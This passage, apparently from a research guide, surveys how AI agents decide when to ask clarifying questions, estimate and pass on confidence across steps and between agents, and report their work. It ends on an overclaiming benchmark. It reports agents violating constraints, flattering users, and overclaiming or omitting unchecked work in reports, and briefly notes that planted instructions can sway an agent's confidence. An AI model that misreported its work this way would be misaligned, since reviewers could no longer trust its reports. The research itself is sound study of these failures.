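The analyst's request for "revenue" is ambiguous because the figure may or may not include a business that the company sold during the year. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that she wants the figure without that business and a 30% chance that she wants it included. A wrong guess would take 60 minutes to discover and redo, while a question would take 5 minutes of her time, including the interruption. Assuming the more likely reading would lose 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If it were 95% sure, it would lose only 3 minutes on average by assuming, so it should go ahead and mention the assumption when it delivers the work. The break-even confidence is 1 − 5 ÷ 60, or about 92%, by the same reasoning as the escalation threshold.

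The assistant also has to choose what to ask. The usual way to compare questions is by expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the uncertainty about what the person wants. Entropy, in bits, measures that uncertainty:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible readings, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is 0 when one reading is certain and 1 when two are equally likely. For a 70/30 split it is 0.88. The gain from a question is then

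expected information gain = H before asking − average H after the answer

where the average weights each possible answer by its probability.

| Question | Expected gain | Chance of a wrong reading afterwards | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "With or without the businesses sold that year?" | 0.88 bits | 0% | 18 |
| "What is the spreadsheet for?" | 0.11 bits | 26% | 2.4 |
| "Shall I list the companies alphabetically?" | 0 bits | 30% | 0 |

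The middle row assumes that "a forecast" would be the answer from 80% of people who want the figure without the sold business and 40% of those who want the other figure. That answer raises the probability of the likelier reading from 70% to 82%, and any other answer lowers it to 44%. This helps, but not enough to justify taking 5 minutes. Only the question in the top row is worth the interruption.

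The rule is therefore to ask the question with the greatest expected gain, if that gain outweighs the interruption. But the number of bits a question yields is not proportional to the time it saves. If none of the companies had sold a business, the top question would still yield 0.88 bits but save no time, because both readings would lead to the same spreadsheet.

*CONTRA* (2026) applies this idea to programming agents, keeping only questions whose answers would change what the program does. Its main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that were necessary) with recall (the share of necessary questions that the agent asked). With a limit of five questions per task, its method had a higher F1 than methods that let the model decide whether to ask, which often missed necessary questions. The result held for agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5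 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The user also has to be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which analyses 700 incomplete software tasks, treats this separately from the importance of the missing information. Asking about a vital detail doesn't help if the user doesn't know the answer. Unnecessary questions also take up the user's effort and add material the model can't use to its context.

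### Training a model to ask informative questions

The calculation above was easy because there were only two readings. An agent serving real customers can't list everything they might want, so Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model to approximate the rule. Their clarifier is a small language model that watches another agent work and decides after each tool call whether to ask the user something. In training, the researchers knew the user's true goal, and they rewarded each question by how much more probable that goal became:

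reward = log-probability of the true goal given the question and answer − log-probability without them

Both terms are averaged over the tokens (word fragments) in the goal, so that long goals do not count for more. The clarifier earns 0 if it stays silent and a negative reward if its question only distracts the model. The simulated user revealed details only when the question was specific and relevant, so the clarifier could not earn rewards by asking "Can you tell me more?"

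The researchers tested the clarifier with five different agents on 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks. Average success rose from 23.6% without clarification to 27.3%. A larger model without this training asked more than twice as many questions, 2.6 per task against 1.2, and success fell to 23.0%. In a test with one agent, the researchers instead rewarded questions that another language model judged to be good. Success fell to 13.2%, below the 15.4% that the agent achieved with no questions, which suggests that a question can seem sensible without getting the agent much useful information.

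A gain of 3.7 percentage points is modest, partly because most failures were not caused by unclear requests. When the researchers gave the same agent the user's full intentions at the start, it succeeded on only 18% of tasks. With the trained clarifier, it succeeded on 17.8%, which is nearly all the improvement that better information could offer. However, the simulated users always knew what they wanted, and Deng and colleagues note that real users may give incomplete or ambiguous answers.

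### Doubt about the request and doubt about ability

A single confidence score doesn't show where a doubt comes from, so an agent can't use it to decide whether to ask for clarification. If an agent is 95% sure it copied a revenue figure correctly but only 70% sure the figure is the kind an analyst wants, its overall confidence is about 67%. It might have the same confidence in a figure from a blurred scan, where asking the analyst what she wants would not help.

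Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested a prompt that separates a model's uncertainty about the request from its confidence in its chosen action. At each step, the model first rates its uncertainty about the request. A rating of 0 means only one interpretation is correct, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. The model then chooses an action and rates its confidence in that action. If the request rating is 0.5 or higher, it must ask for clarification.

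The tests took place in a simulated online shop and a simulated household. Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks, such as a product's colour or where a mug should go, and ran 100 tasks for each method and setting with five models. On average, separating the two kinds of doubt raised F1 by about 0.28 compared with prompting for a single confidence score, and by 0.21 compared with a version that also kept a record of earlier scores.

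The absolute results are less impressive, with an average F1 of 0.46 in the shop and 0.68 in the household. An agent that asked for clarification on every task would score 0.67 in both, because half the tasks were incomplete and it would catch all of them. Accuracy is a fairer measure here because it gives full weight to unnecessary questions, so always asking would score 50%. The method's accuracy was 68% in the household, which is useful, but 49% in the shop, which is no better than chance.

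GPT-5.1 shows the contrast most clearly. In the household, it asked about 48% of the incomplete tasks, and 94% of the tasks it asked about were incomplete. In the shop, it asked about only around 10% of the incomplete tasks, and most of its questions concerned tasks that were already complete. This is probably because "put a mug somewhere" is visibly vague, whereas a request for a shirt under a certain price reads like a complete instruction even if the buyer had a colour in mind.

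The extra ratings also seem to divert some of the model's effort from the task. Average success fell from 28.6% with the single score to 27.0% with the separate ones. In tasks where only the new method failed, Matsnev often found that the model's reasoning covered at length whether the request was complete and only briefly what action to take. This is a reason to assess the request once at the start and again only when there is new information.

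### Which gaps agents notice

The most detailed evidence on incomplete requests comes from *AM-Bench* by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026). They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or producing a sales report, and wrote six incomplete versions of each. In each version, the goal, the context (which data and tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent may access or change) were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tool calls, for a total of 20,160 runs.

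| What is unclear | Task completed | Constraints respected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal is unclear, the person usually finds out, because the work comes back unfinished. Some of those runs stopped to ask a question that nobody answered. Unclear context raises the cost, as agents processed over 60% more tokens than with complete instructions. Unclear constraints are more dangerous because the work looks finished. The 0% in the last row is partly a result of the test's design, since no agent can obey a rule it has never seen. The row for ambiguous constraints is more informative,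 because those agents had some indication of a restriction and still violated it in more than half of the runs.

Agents could have asked about the constraints but seldom did. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took every run in which an agent asked a question and replaced the run's result with that agent's average result under complete instructions. The estimated success rate rose by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only about 3 when the constraints were unclear. The researchers therefore advise users to state permitted actions and data access first, then the required result, then the inputs.

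The harness also influenced how often agents asked. With the NullClaw harness, they asked in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. Performance on complete instructions was a poor guide to performance on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with complete instructions, but came fourth and last of the five models on the incomplete versions.

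### How early a question has to come

Clarification helps less once the agent has built on a wrong assumption. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld a detail from the agent and supplied it at a fixed point in the task. They counted how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. In a set of short tool-use tasks, the rate was 80% when the agent knew the full goal from the start and 40% when it never learned the missing part. Supplying the missing part 10% of the way through the task gave a rate of 78%, and supplying it at 30% gave 50%. By 70%, supplying it made no difference.

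Information about inputs, such as which file to use, was worth less to begin with but lost its value more slowly than information about goals. The success rate was 46% with an early answer, 36% with one at the halfway point and 33% with none. An answer 90% of the way through lowered it to 25%, which was worse than giving no answer. Some of these results come from only a handful of tasks. The steep fall for goals is much larger than the differences between later points, so it is safer to act on.

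Left to decide when to ask questions, models from late 2025 asked too late, if at all. In a study of 300 sessions on office tasks with missing information, the agent could question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively.

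Some gaps appear only during the work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the company Scale AI, uses tasks with missing or contradictory details that an agent discovers only as it explores. In the spreadsheet task, the assistant has no reason to ask about sold businesses until it opens a report that lists two revenue figures. A sensible compromise is for the assistant to look through a few reports first, then ask the analyst all its questions at once before filling in any cells.

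### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzes 500,000 Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude stops or the user stops it.

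Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for stops and interruptions. When Claude stopped on its own, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Of the interruptions by users, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 5% were to change the requirements. Claude probably should have asked for some of that missing context, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

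The numbers also don't show whether Claude asked the right questions. Anthropic takes the rise in questions with complexity as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers. Suppose 20 out of 100 requests contain a real gap, and two agents each ask a question on 20 of the 100. The first agent's picks include 16 of the requests with gaps, while the second picks at random and hits about 4. Both have a question rate of 20%, but precision and recall are 80% for the first agent and about 20% for the second.

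To find out which of the two an agent resembles, someone has to check a sample of requests for gaps, including requests the agent asked nothing about. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* labels the gaps in its tasks and scores agents on both precision and recall, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on this score became better at asking and completed more tasks, including in areas outside its training.

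### Marking a brief as firm, guessed or open

Much of the context that users supply by interrupting could go in the original request. Users usually state everything in a request with the same confidence, whether they have checked it, half remember it or haven't thought about it. Three labels are enough to distinguish these cases.

| Mark | Example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | "Use only the audited annual reports." | Follow it, and ask before departing from it |
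| Guessed | "I think they all report in euros." | Check, go by the evidence and report any difference |
| Open | "I haven't decided whether to include businesses they sold." | Record both figures if that takes little time; otherwise choose one and say so |

The "open" mark is for details the requester has not yet decided, a case most benchmarks leave out. *ClarEval* (2026), for example, creates vague programming tasks by omitting or blurring details in complete ones, so there is always an original answer to recover. If a real requester has no answer yet and says so, the assistant won't waste a question on it.

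Whether systems respond to such marks is less certain. The puzzle experiments by Poelitz and colleagues offer only indirect evidence, because they varied how vague the instructions were but nobody labelled an instruction as a guess. When the wording was vaguer, the models reported more doubt and declined to place a piece more often, but they still seldom asked for clarification. With the original instructions and images of the board, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. GPT-5 aimed its questions reasonably well, asking twice as often on turns where the AI partner in the original recordings had chosen the wrong piece as on turns where that partner had chosen correctly.

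The same experiments help explain why similar-looking pieces raised the error rate without raising the reported doubt. On 38% of turns, adding look-alikes made the model favour a different piece, usually one of the look-alikes, with almost as much confidence. The models did not divide their belief among the candidates. A requester who knows about a near-duplicate should therefore name it and say which one she means ("there are two revenue lines, and I want the lower one"), because the assistant may not detect the ambiguity.

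*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023), a study led from the University of Cambridge, is the most direct test of people marking their uncertainty, though it is older and used a different kind of AI. Its systems were image classifiers that first identify features, such as a bird's wing colour, and then use them to name the species. When a person corrects a feature, the classifier updates its answer. Designers of such systems had generally assumed that the person is always certain and correct.

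When the researchers let people express doubt, classifiers trained only on labels without uncertainty performed badly. In a test with simulated doubt, uncertain corrections improved the classifiers' answers much less than certain ones did. Training on uncertain labels helped, as long as the labels were not too uncertain. In an existing collection of bird photographs, people had marked their descriptions "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The classifier needed a number for "probably", and the choice of number sometimes changed its accuracy dramatically. The assumption about what the doubt covered also mattered. Someone unsure whether a beak is pointed or dagger-shaped may be certain that it isn't rounded, but a single "probably" doesn't convey that.

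Collins and colleagues then asked 89 people to give a probability for each plausible option. This captured more of what they knew, but the classifiers had trouble using it, and some uncertain corrections made a right answer wrong. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, but a few were very poorly calibrated. In her doctoral thesis, *The Study and Design of Human-AI Thought Partnerships* (2025), Collins describes a trade-off in how much detail to ask people for. Covering too many possibilities weakens what the system can learn, while marks that are too coarse make it brittle.

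Language models need not assign a fixed number to "probably", so the 2023 results may not carry over to them. The word is still ambiguous, but a requester can remove most of the ambiguity by naming the remaining options: "Probably without the sold businesses, possibly with them, but not the adjusted figure from the press release." To test whether its assistant responds to stated uncertainty, a team can put the same false detail in two copies of a brief, presented as certain in one and as a guess in the other. If the assistant checks the detail no more often when it is presented as a guess, the stated uncertainty is not affecting its work.

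## Estimating confidence during the work and passing it on

The flags and thresholds described so far assume that an assistant can attach a confidence estimate to its work. A team can get this estimate by asking the model, comparing several of its answers, examining the probabilities and internal states behind an answer, or testing the result. Each method misses some kinds of error, and all of them become harder to use when an agent takes many steps and hands its results to another agent.

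### Asking the model

The simplest method is to add a line to the prompt asking the model how likely the last action is to be right. This works with any model, including those a company offers only through a text interface, and adds one line of output per step. In four sets of agent runs by Lin and colleagues, the models gave a usable number at more than 99% of steps.

The model generates its confidence number the same way it generates the rest of its answer, so the number can be wrong for the same reasons. Models tend to give high, round numbers, and training on human preferences can make them more overconfident. The number may also change with the wording of the question or with what the model infers the user wants. A malicious instruction in a document the agent reads can affect both the agent's action and its stated confidence in that action.

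### Comparing several answers

A model that is guessing often gives different answers when someone repeats the question. Suppose an assistant reads the same blurred revenue figure ten times. It answers "4.2 million" three times, "€4.2m" twice, "4,200,000" twice and "3.9 million" three times. Treating these as four answers gives an entropy of 1.97 bits, which makes the assistant look less sure than it is. Grouping them by meaning leaves two answers, split 70/30, and an entropy of 0.88 bits. Researchers call the grouped measure semantic entropy. A separate language model usually does the grouping by judging whether two answers imply each other.

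Sampling needs no access to the model's internals, but it misses any mistake that the model makes every time, such as overlooking the note "in thousands" at the top of a report. It also takes a lot of compute for agents, since ten samples at each of 50 steps means 500 generations for one task.

Actions are harder to compare than answers. Two differently worded database queries may return the same table, and a single query may return different results from one day to the next. Some actions can't be sampled repeatedly because each run has a real effect, such as sending another email.

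### Reading probabilities and internal states

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but the result depends heavily on length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 3-token answer has a probability of about 0.73 and a 30-token answer about 0.04. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities reduces this problem. A low average doesn't necessarily mean the answer is doubtful, since the model may have been choosing between several good ways to say the same thing.

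Token probabilities are produced along with the answer, so they take no extra computation, and they show which parts of a sentence are uncertain. For example, a method called FLARE drafts the next sentence and searches for evidence if any token in it falls below a set probability. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar method for programming, in which the model measures its uncertainty at critical points, such as the start of a new line, and reasons at length only when the uncertainty is high. However, Oh and colleagues point out that the companies behind most of the leading models don't consistently make token probabilities available.

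A team with full access to a model can also train a small classifier, or probe, to predict errors from the model's internal activations. A probe takes little enough compute to run at every step. But none of the 120 papers that Lin and colleagues surveyed tested whether a probe trained on factual questions can detect wrong actions in a long task.

*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on the same answers. Small open models answered 1,024 questions in each setting, using a search tool for up to six steps. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article, and StrategyQA questions are yes-or-no and take some reasoning. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

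| Method | HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | StrategyQA, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reader of internal states | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, ten runs | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Average entropy of tokens | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the whole output | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The reader did best in every setting, but unlike the other methods, it was trained on 512 answers labelled right or wrong, so some of its lead may come from the labels. On StrategyQA, where the lead was small, a team without labelled data would lose little by using semantic entropy.

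### Testing the result

Unlike the other methods, a test provides evidence from outside the model. An agent that writes a program can run it, and an assistant that copies a column of figures can check that they add up to the total printed in the report. Asking the model to review its own answer is a much weaker check. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their reasoning errors, and they are better at fixing an error when somebody tells them where it is.

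A test changes a confidence by an amount that depends on how many errors it catches. Suppose a figure has a 90% chance of being right, and the test accepts every right figure but also 30% of the wrong ones. After a pass, the chance that the figure is right is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 97%

If the test accepted 90% of the wrong figures, a pass would raise the chance that the figure is right only to 91%. A reader therefore learns little from "tests passed" without knowing roughly what the tests cover. A column can add up to the printed total and still be in the wrong currency, and a search for the wrong company can return a valid page.

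Oh and colleagues tried two of the methods that need less computation on longer work, using simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a customer and changes records. They averaged token probabilities or stated confidence over all the agent's actions and tested whether the average predicted success. For GPT-4.1, the AUROC ranged from 0.575 to 0.685. For Kimi-K2.5, an open model from early 2026, it ranged from 0.468 to 0.664. Stated confidence was the best method in one of GPT-4.1's two sets of tasks and the worst in the other. Averaging may be part of the problem, because one low-confidence step among thirty high-confidence ones barely changes the average, even if the whole task depends on that step.

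### From single steps to the whole task

If a task requires 20 independent steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, the chance of completing it is only about 67%, because the success rates multiply. Errors in the confidence assigned to each step also compound. If each step actually succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of completing the task is about 36%, so overestimating each step by three percentage points overestimates the whole task by 31.

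Lin and colleagues use a two-step agent and a fair coin to prove that calibrated confidence in each step doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole task. In one version, both steps succeed if the coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% in each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 25%, but the agent completes the task 50% of the time. In the other version, the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails. The confidence in each step is still calibrated and the product is still 25%, but the agent never completes the task.

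The difference comes from the correlation between the steps. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With both rates at 50%, this is 0.25 + 0.25ρ. It gives 50% when ρ is 1, 25% when ρ is 0, and 0% when ρ is −1.

Multiplication always gives the exact result if, instead of each step's overall success rate, it uses the chance that the step succeeds given that every earlier step did. In the first coin example, the second step always succeeds if the first one did, so the result is 0.5 × 1 = 50%. In the second example, it never does, so the result is 0.5 × 0 = 0%. These chances are harder to estimate for later steps, because fewer past runs reach them without an error.

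To find out whether overconfidence or ignoring correlation matters more, Lin and colleagues gave a model chains of four unrelated questions. In one condition, the model answered 150 chains of mathematics problems, each chain in a single conversation. Multiplying its stated confidences gave an average estimate of 84% for getting all four right. Multiplying its actual accuracy on the four questions gave 37%, and it got all four right in 42% of the chains. Overconfidence therefore raised the estimate by 47 points, while ignoring the correlation lowered it by 5. The correlation was weak, and the other three conditions showed no clear correlation, which is unsurprising for unrelated questions.

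Dependence matters more when later steps build on earlier ones. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, a step counted as an error if it took the agent further from its goal. For one model, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would still be free of errors, but 62% were. After 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual share was 27%.

All of this multiplication treats the first error as fatal, whereas many agents notice a failed step and try again. A method by Tran-Truong and Le, which Lin and colleagues review, allows for recovery by tracking which state the agent is in. Suppose that at each step an agent that is on track has a 10% chance of finishing, a 10% chance of getting stuck and an 80% chance of carrying on. A stuck agent has a 30% chance of getting back on track, a 20% chance of failing for good and a 50% chance of staying stuck. If r is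 the chance of eventual success from each state, then

r(on track) = 0.1 + 0.8 × r(on track) + 0.1 × r(stuck)

r(stuck) = 0.3 × r(on track) + 0.5 × r(stuck)

Solving the two equations gives 71% for an agent that is on track and 43% for one that is stuck. A team can estimate the transition rates from a modest number of past runs if the chosen states describe the work well. For example, if "stuck" covers both a slow website and a deleted file, the 43% will be wrong for both.

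### How stated confidence drifts during a run

Agents can also state their confidence in the whole task and update it as they work. Lin and colleagues tested this with an agent that answered 300 HotpotQA questions by searching for articles, taking at most six steps per question. At every step, the agent gave the probability that its final answer would be correct, which produced 954 checkpoints. The signed gap in the table is the average stated probability minus the share of runs that succeeded, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

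| Step | Runs that reached it | Stated chance of success | Actual success | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.490 | 0.657 | −0.166 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.634 | 0.659 | −0.025 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.842 | 0.680 | +0.163 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.624 | 0.345 | +0.278 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.559 | 0.276 | +0.283 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.453 | 0.133 | +0.320 |

The agent was underconfident at first and far too confident by the end. Its confidence fell after the third step, but its success rate fell much faster, because the longest runs were mostly the ones going badly. Only 2 of the 15 runs that reached the sixth step succeeded.

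The calibration error across all 954 checkpoints was 0.125, but this single figure does not show the drift. Within each band of confidence, estimates that were too low at early checkpoints cancel estimates that were too high at late ones. The first three steps also supply 855 of the checkpoints, so the worst errors, which come later, have little effect on the overall figure.

Correcting the confidence without regard to the step made the drift even harder to see. The researchers fitted a curve that converts each stated probability into a more accurate one. The overall error fell to 0.028, but a team that checked only that number would have missed that the gap at step 4 was still 0.263 and that the gaps at steps 5 and 6 had grown to 0.316 and 0.414.

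This test used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model released in 2024, so the numbers may not describe current systems. The runs were also short, and 201 of the 300 had exactly three steps. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the test in August 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of Google's leading models at the time, using the same questions and prompts.

Gemini answered more of the questions correctly, 71.7% against 65.7%, but its overall calibration error was twice as large, at 0.248. It was overconfident at every step, by an average of 0.245 at early checkpoints and 0.608 at late ones, although only 13 checkpoints counted as late. Its confidence was still useful for ranking, since it separated successful from failed runs better than the step number did. A reviewer could have used it to decide which answers to check first, but taking it at face value would have led her to check too few. GPT-5.4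 was also poorly calibrated in Kale's tests on single questions, and its ranking of trivia answers was close to chance. Neither result supports treating a leading model's "90%" as a 90% chance without checking it against past work.

### A task with 50 steps

The drift was larger on longer tasks. In the ALFWorld simulation, Lin and colleagues gave two small open models up to 50 steps to complete a chore. The models stated their confidence in each step and in the whole task. The simulation's built-in expert planner showed whether each step had taken the model further from its goal.

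| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 512 | 416 |
| Runs that succeeded | 51.4% | 31.7% |
| Gap for the whole task, steps 1–10 | −0.117 | +0.301 |
| Gap for the whole task, steps 41–50 | +0.420 | +0.832 |
| Gap for the current step, early | −0.225 | −0.107 |
| Gap for the current step, late | −0.311 | −0.133 |
| AUROC of confidence in the whole task | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| AUROC of the step number alone | 0.755 | 0.768 |

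Late in a run, both models had too little confidence in the current step and far too much in the task. If an agent says only that it is "80% confident", it is therefore unclear whether it means the step or the task, and correcting one kind of confidence wouldn't correct the other.

The number of steps taken predicted failure better than anything the models stated about the task. Successful runs tended to finish early, while failing ones continued towards the limit, so a high step count suggested that a run would fail. Llama's confidence had an AUROC of 0.293, which means it was generally higher in runs that failed, so a reviewer who trusted the most confident runs would have done worse than one who picked at random.

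The errors also came early. In runs that contained an error, the first one came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama, and both models had given that action a confidence of about 85%. In roughly 60% of these cases, the agent later got back to a point as close to the goal as before, but only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents used to undo the damage. A warning that arrives once the run is visibly in trouble is too late to save those steps.

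These are small models in a simulated house, and the step labels depend on how the planner defines progress. For Llama, the researchers also had to discard 3 of 16 rounds because the planner took too long. But late overconfidence appeared in all four combinations of model and task, including the one with Gemini. The early gap was negative for the two Qwen models and positive for the other two, so a team could not apply one general correction in advance.

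### Losing the alternatives when a result is passed on

Suppose one agent decides that a company's revenue is probably 412 million euros but might be 437 million. It passes "412 million" to a second agent, which calculates a profit margin from it. A third agent writes that margins have improved. Neither later agent knows that the revenue figure was in doubt, and if the second agent finds 437 million in another document, it has no reason to connect that number with the one it was given.

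Passing on a probability as well helps, but the next agent also needs to know the alternatives and what supported them. Shi and colleagues tested how much this matters in experiments with two stages, both based on the same small model, Qwen3-8B. The first stage received part of the evidence for a question and produced an initial assessment. The second received a handoff from the first, followed by new evidence, and could change the answer, but it did not have the first stage's evidence.

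The researchers compared several forms of handoff. One contained only the candidate answers and their probabilities. Another summarized the first stage's evidence in at most 128 tokens of text. The full version combined the probabilities with the model's internal representation of each candidate answer. The first stage answered 758 of the 2,306 questions incorrectly. The questions came from four sets, and the table gives totals across them.

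| Handoff | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers and probabilities | 186 | 109 | 77 |
| Text summary of the evidence | 255 | 87 | 168 |
| Probabilities and internal representations | 289 | 86 | 203 |

The full handoff did best on all four sets, but the short summary is more relevant for most teams. It more than doubled the net gain from probabilities alone, it works with any model, and people can read it. Internal representations require access to the model's hidden states, and a different model may not be able to use them. The study covers models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the advantage of internal representations may differ in larger ones.

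The difference was clearest on HotpotQA, where the answer can be any name or phrase instead of a choice from a fixed list. The second stage corrected 1 of 267 wrong answers with probabilities alone, 11 with the summary, and 21 with the full handoff. Even 21 is a small share, partly because the second stage could choose only among candidates that the first stage had proposed, regardless of later evidence.

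One of the recorded cases shows how keeping an unlikely alternative can help. On a multiple-choice statistics question, the first stage gave option D a 91.6% chance and option B, the correct answer, 5.1%. B rose to 76.9% after the system received a worked derivation, and to 87.3% after the derivation was checked. With the updates switched off, the system stayed with D. Shi and colleagues picked this example afterwards, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

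Uncertainty can get lost in an agent's memory, just as it can in a handoff. If an agent stores a guess without recording how confident it was, the guess will look like a fact when the agent retrieves it a week later. An entry that was correct when stored may also be out of date. The risk is greater when several agents share a memory, because they can all start from the same mistake.

### When agents copy one another

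Models that work separately can agree on a wrong answer because they have the same weaknesses. Agents that read one another's messages can also agree because they have copied one another's answers.

Suppose three agents answer a question with two possible answers, and each is right 70% of the time. If they work independently and all agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If the second and third agents copy the first one's answer, the vote is also unanimous, but the probability that it is right is still 70%.

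Copying also undermines rules for deciding when to end a discussion. Under one rule that Lin and colleagues describe, the team multiplies the odds as new evidence comes in, and stops once the odds are high enough to accept the answer or low enough to pass the question on. If the team tolerates a 5% risk of each kind of mistake, it accepts the answer at odds of 19 to 1. Three independent votes aren't enough to reach that limit, but a fourth raises the odds to about 30 to 1 and ends the discussion. If the other three agents just copied the first, the true odds are still 2.3 to 1.

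Language models may be especially prone to this. Assistants trained on human preferences sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user questions it, because the people who rated answers during training rewarded agreement. Lin and colleagues suggest that a confident message from another agent may have the same effect. If so, letting agents see one another's confidence could spread a mistake faster, especially when the most confident agent is wrong.

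The simplest precaution is to have each agent record an answer before it sees anyone else's. A reviewer can then see any later changes and ask whether an agent changed its answer because of new evidence or only because it was outnumbered. Using agents with different specialisms or sources also helps, since copies of one general model are more likely to share its errors. Where agents build on one another's work, the sender of each message should say which claims it checked and which it took from another agent, so that the reader doesn't mistake one judgment repeated by four agents for four independent judgments.

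### What a useful intermediate note contains

A note between steps has to give the next agent enough information to change the result if new evidence calls for it. In the spreadsheet task, it might read:

> Row 48 lists revenue as €412 million, which is about 70% likely to be the right figure. The alternative is €437 million (about 25% likely), which includes the packaging business sold in June. Both figures are on page 63 of the annual report, and the brief doesn't say which to use. I haven't compared either with the segment table. Rows 49 to 52 depend on this choice.

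The two probabilities add up to 95%, which leaves 5% for an answer not on the list. They apply only to this row, so confidence in the whole spreadsheet would need a separate line. The page number lets the next agent check the evidence directly instead of relying on a summary. The reason for the doubt shows that asking the analyst would settle the matter but rereading the page would not.

The sentence about the segment table keeps the next agent from assuming somebody has already made the comparison. The last sentence specifies what to redo if the choice is wrong. If the figure had come from another agent or from memory, the note would also need to give that source and its date, so that nobody later counts the original and the copy as two pieces of evidence.

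Writing such a note for all 200 figures would make the doubtful ones hard to find. Long notes also add to the text that every later step has to process, a problem that Shi and colleagues designed their internal representations to avoid. For most rows, a value and a page number are enough. The full note is worth including when the confidence is below the escalation threshold or when many later steps depend on the result. Those notes should stay attached to the figures at every later step, because an agent that condenses its history to save space may otherwise keep "€412 million" and drop the rest.

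## Reporting what was done, checked and left undone

When an agent finishes a task, it usually hands over the result with a work report, its own account of what it did. The full record of its actions may run to hundreds of tool calls, so the reviewer often reads only the report unless something looks wrong. An agent that resumes the job later may also rely on the report. Even if the agent has kept track of every doubt through the earlier steps, it can still leave one out of the report.

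### Overclaims, omissions and unsupported certainty

Suppose the analyst asks the assistant to copy 200 figures and compare each one with a second table in the same company report. The assistant copies all 200 but compares only 150. If it writes "I compared all 200 figures", it is overclaiming, because its own record shows only 150 comparisons. If it writes "I copied 200 figures and used the second tables as a cross-check", the statement is true but omits the fact that 50 figures weren't compared. If it writes "The figures are correct", it claims more certainty than the evidence supports. Even 200 comparisons wouldn't justify that claim, since both tables could be for the wrong year.

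A reviewer can find an overclaim by comparing the statement with the record. An omission leaves no statement to compare, so she has to start from a list of what the task required and look for what is missing. To recognise unsupported certainty, she has to know what a given check can establish, and she can't learn that from a log.

An agent can do any of this without intending to deceive. The quality of the report is also separate from the quality of the work, since an agent can overclaim about a correct spreadsheet or report honestly on a bad one.

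### How OverclaimBench measures coverage

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents misreport how much of a job they did. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench (September 2026), gives an agent a folder of files to review and asks for a one-page brief that includes how the agent scoped its review. Each folder contains a few planted defects.

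| Scenario | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers |
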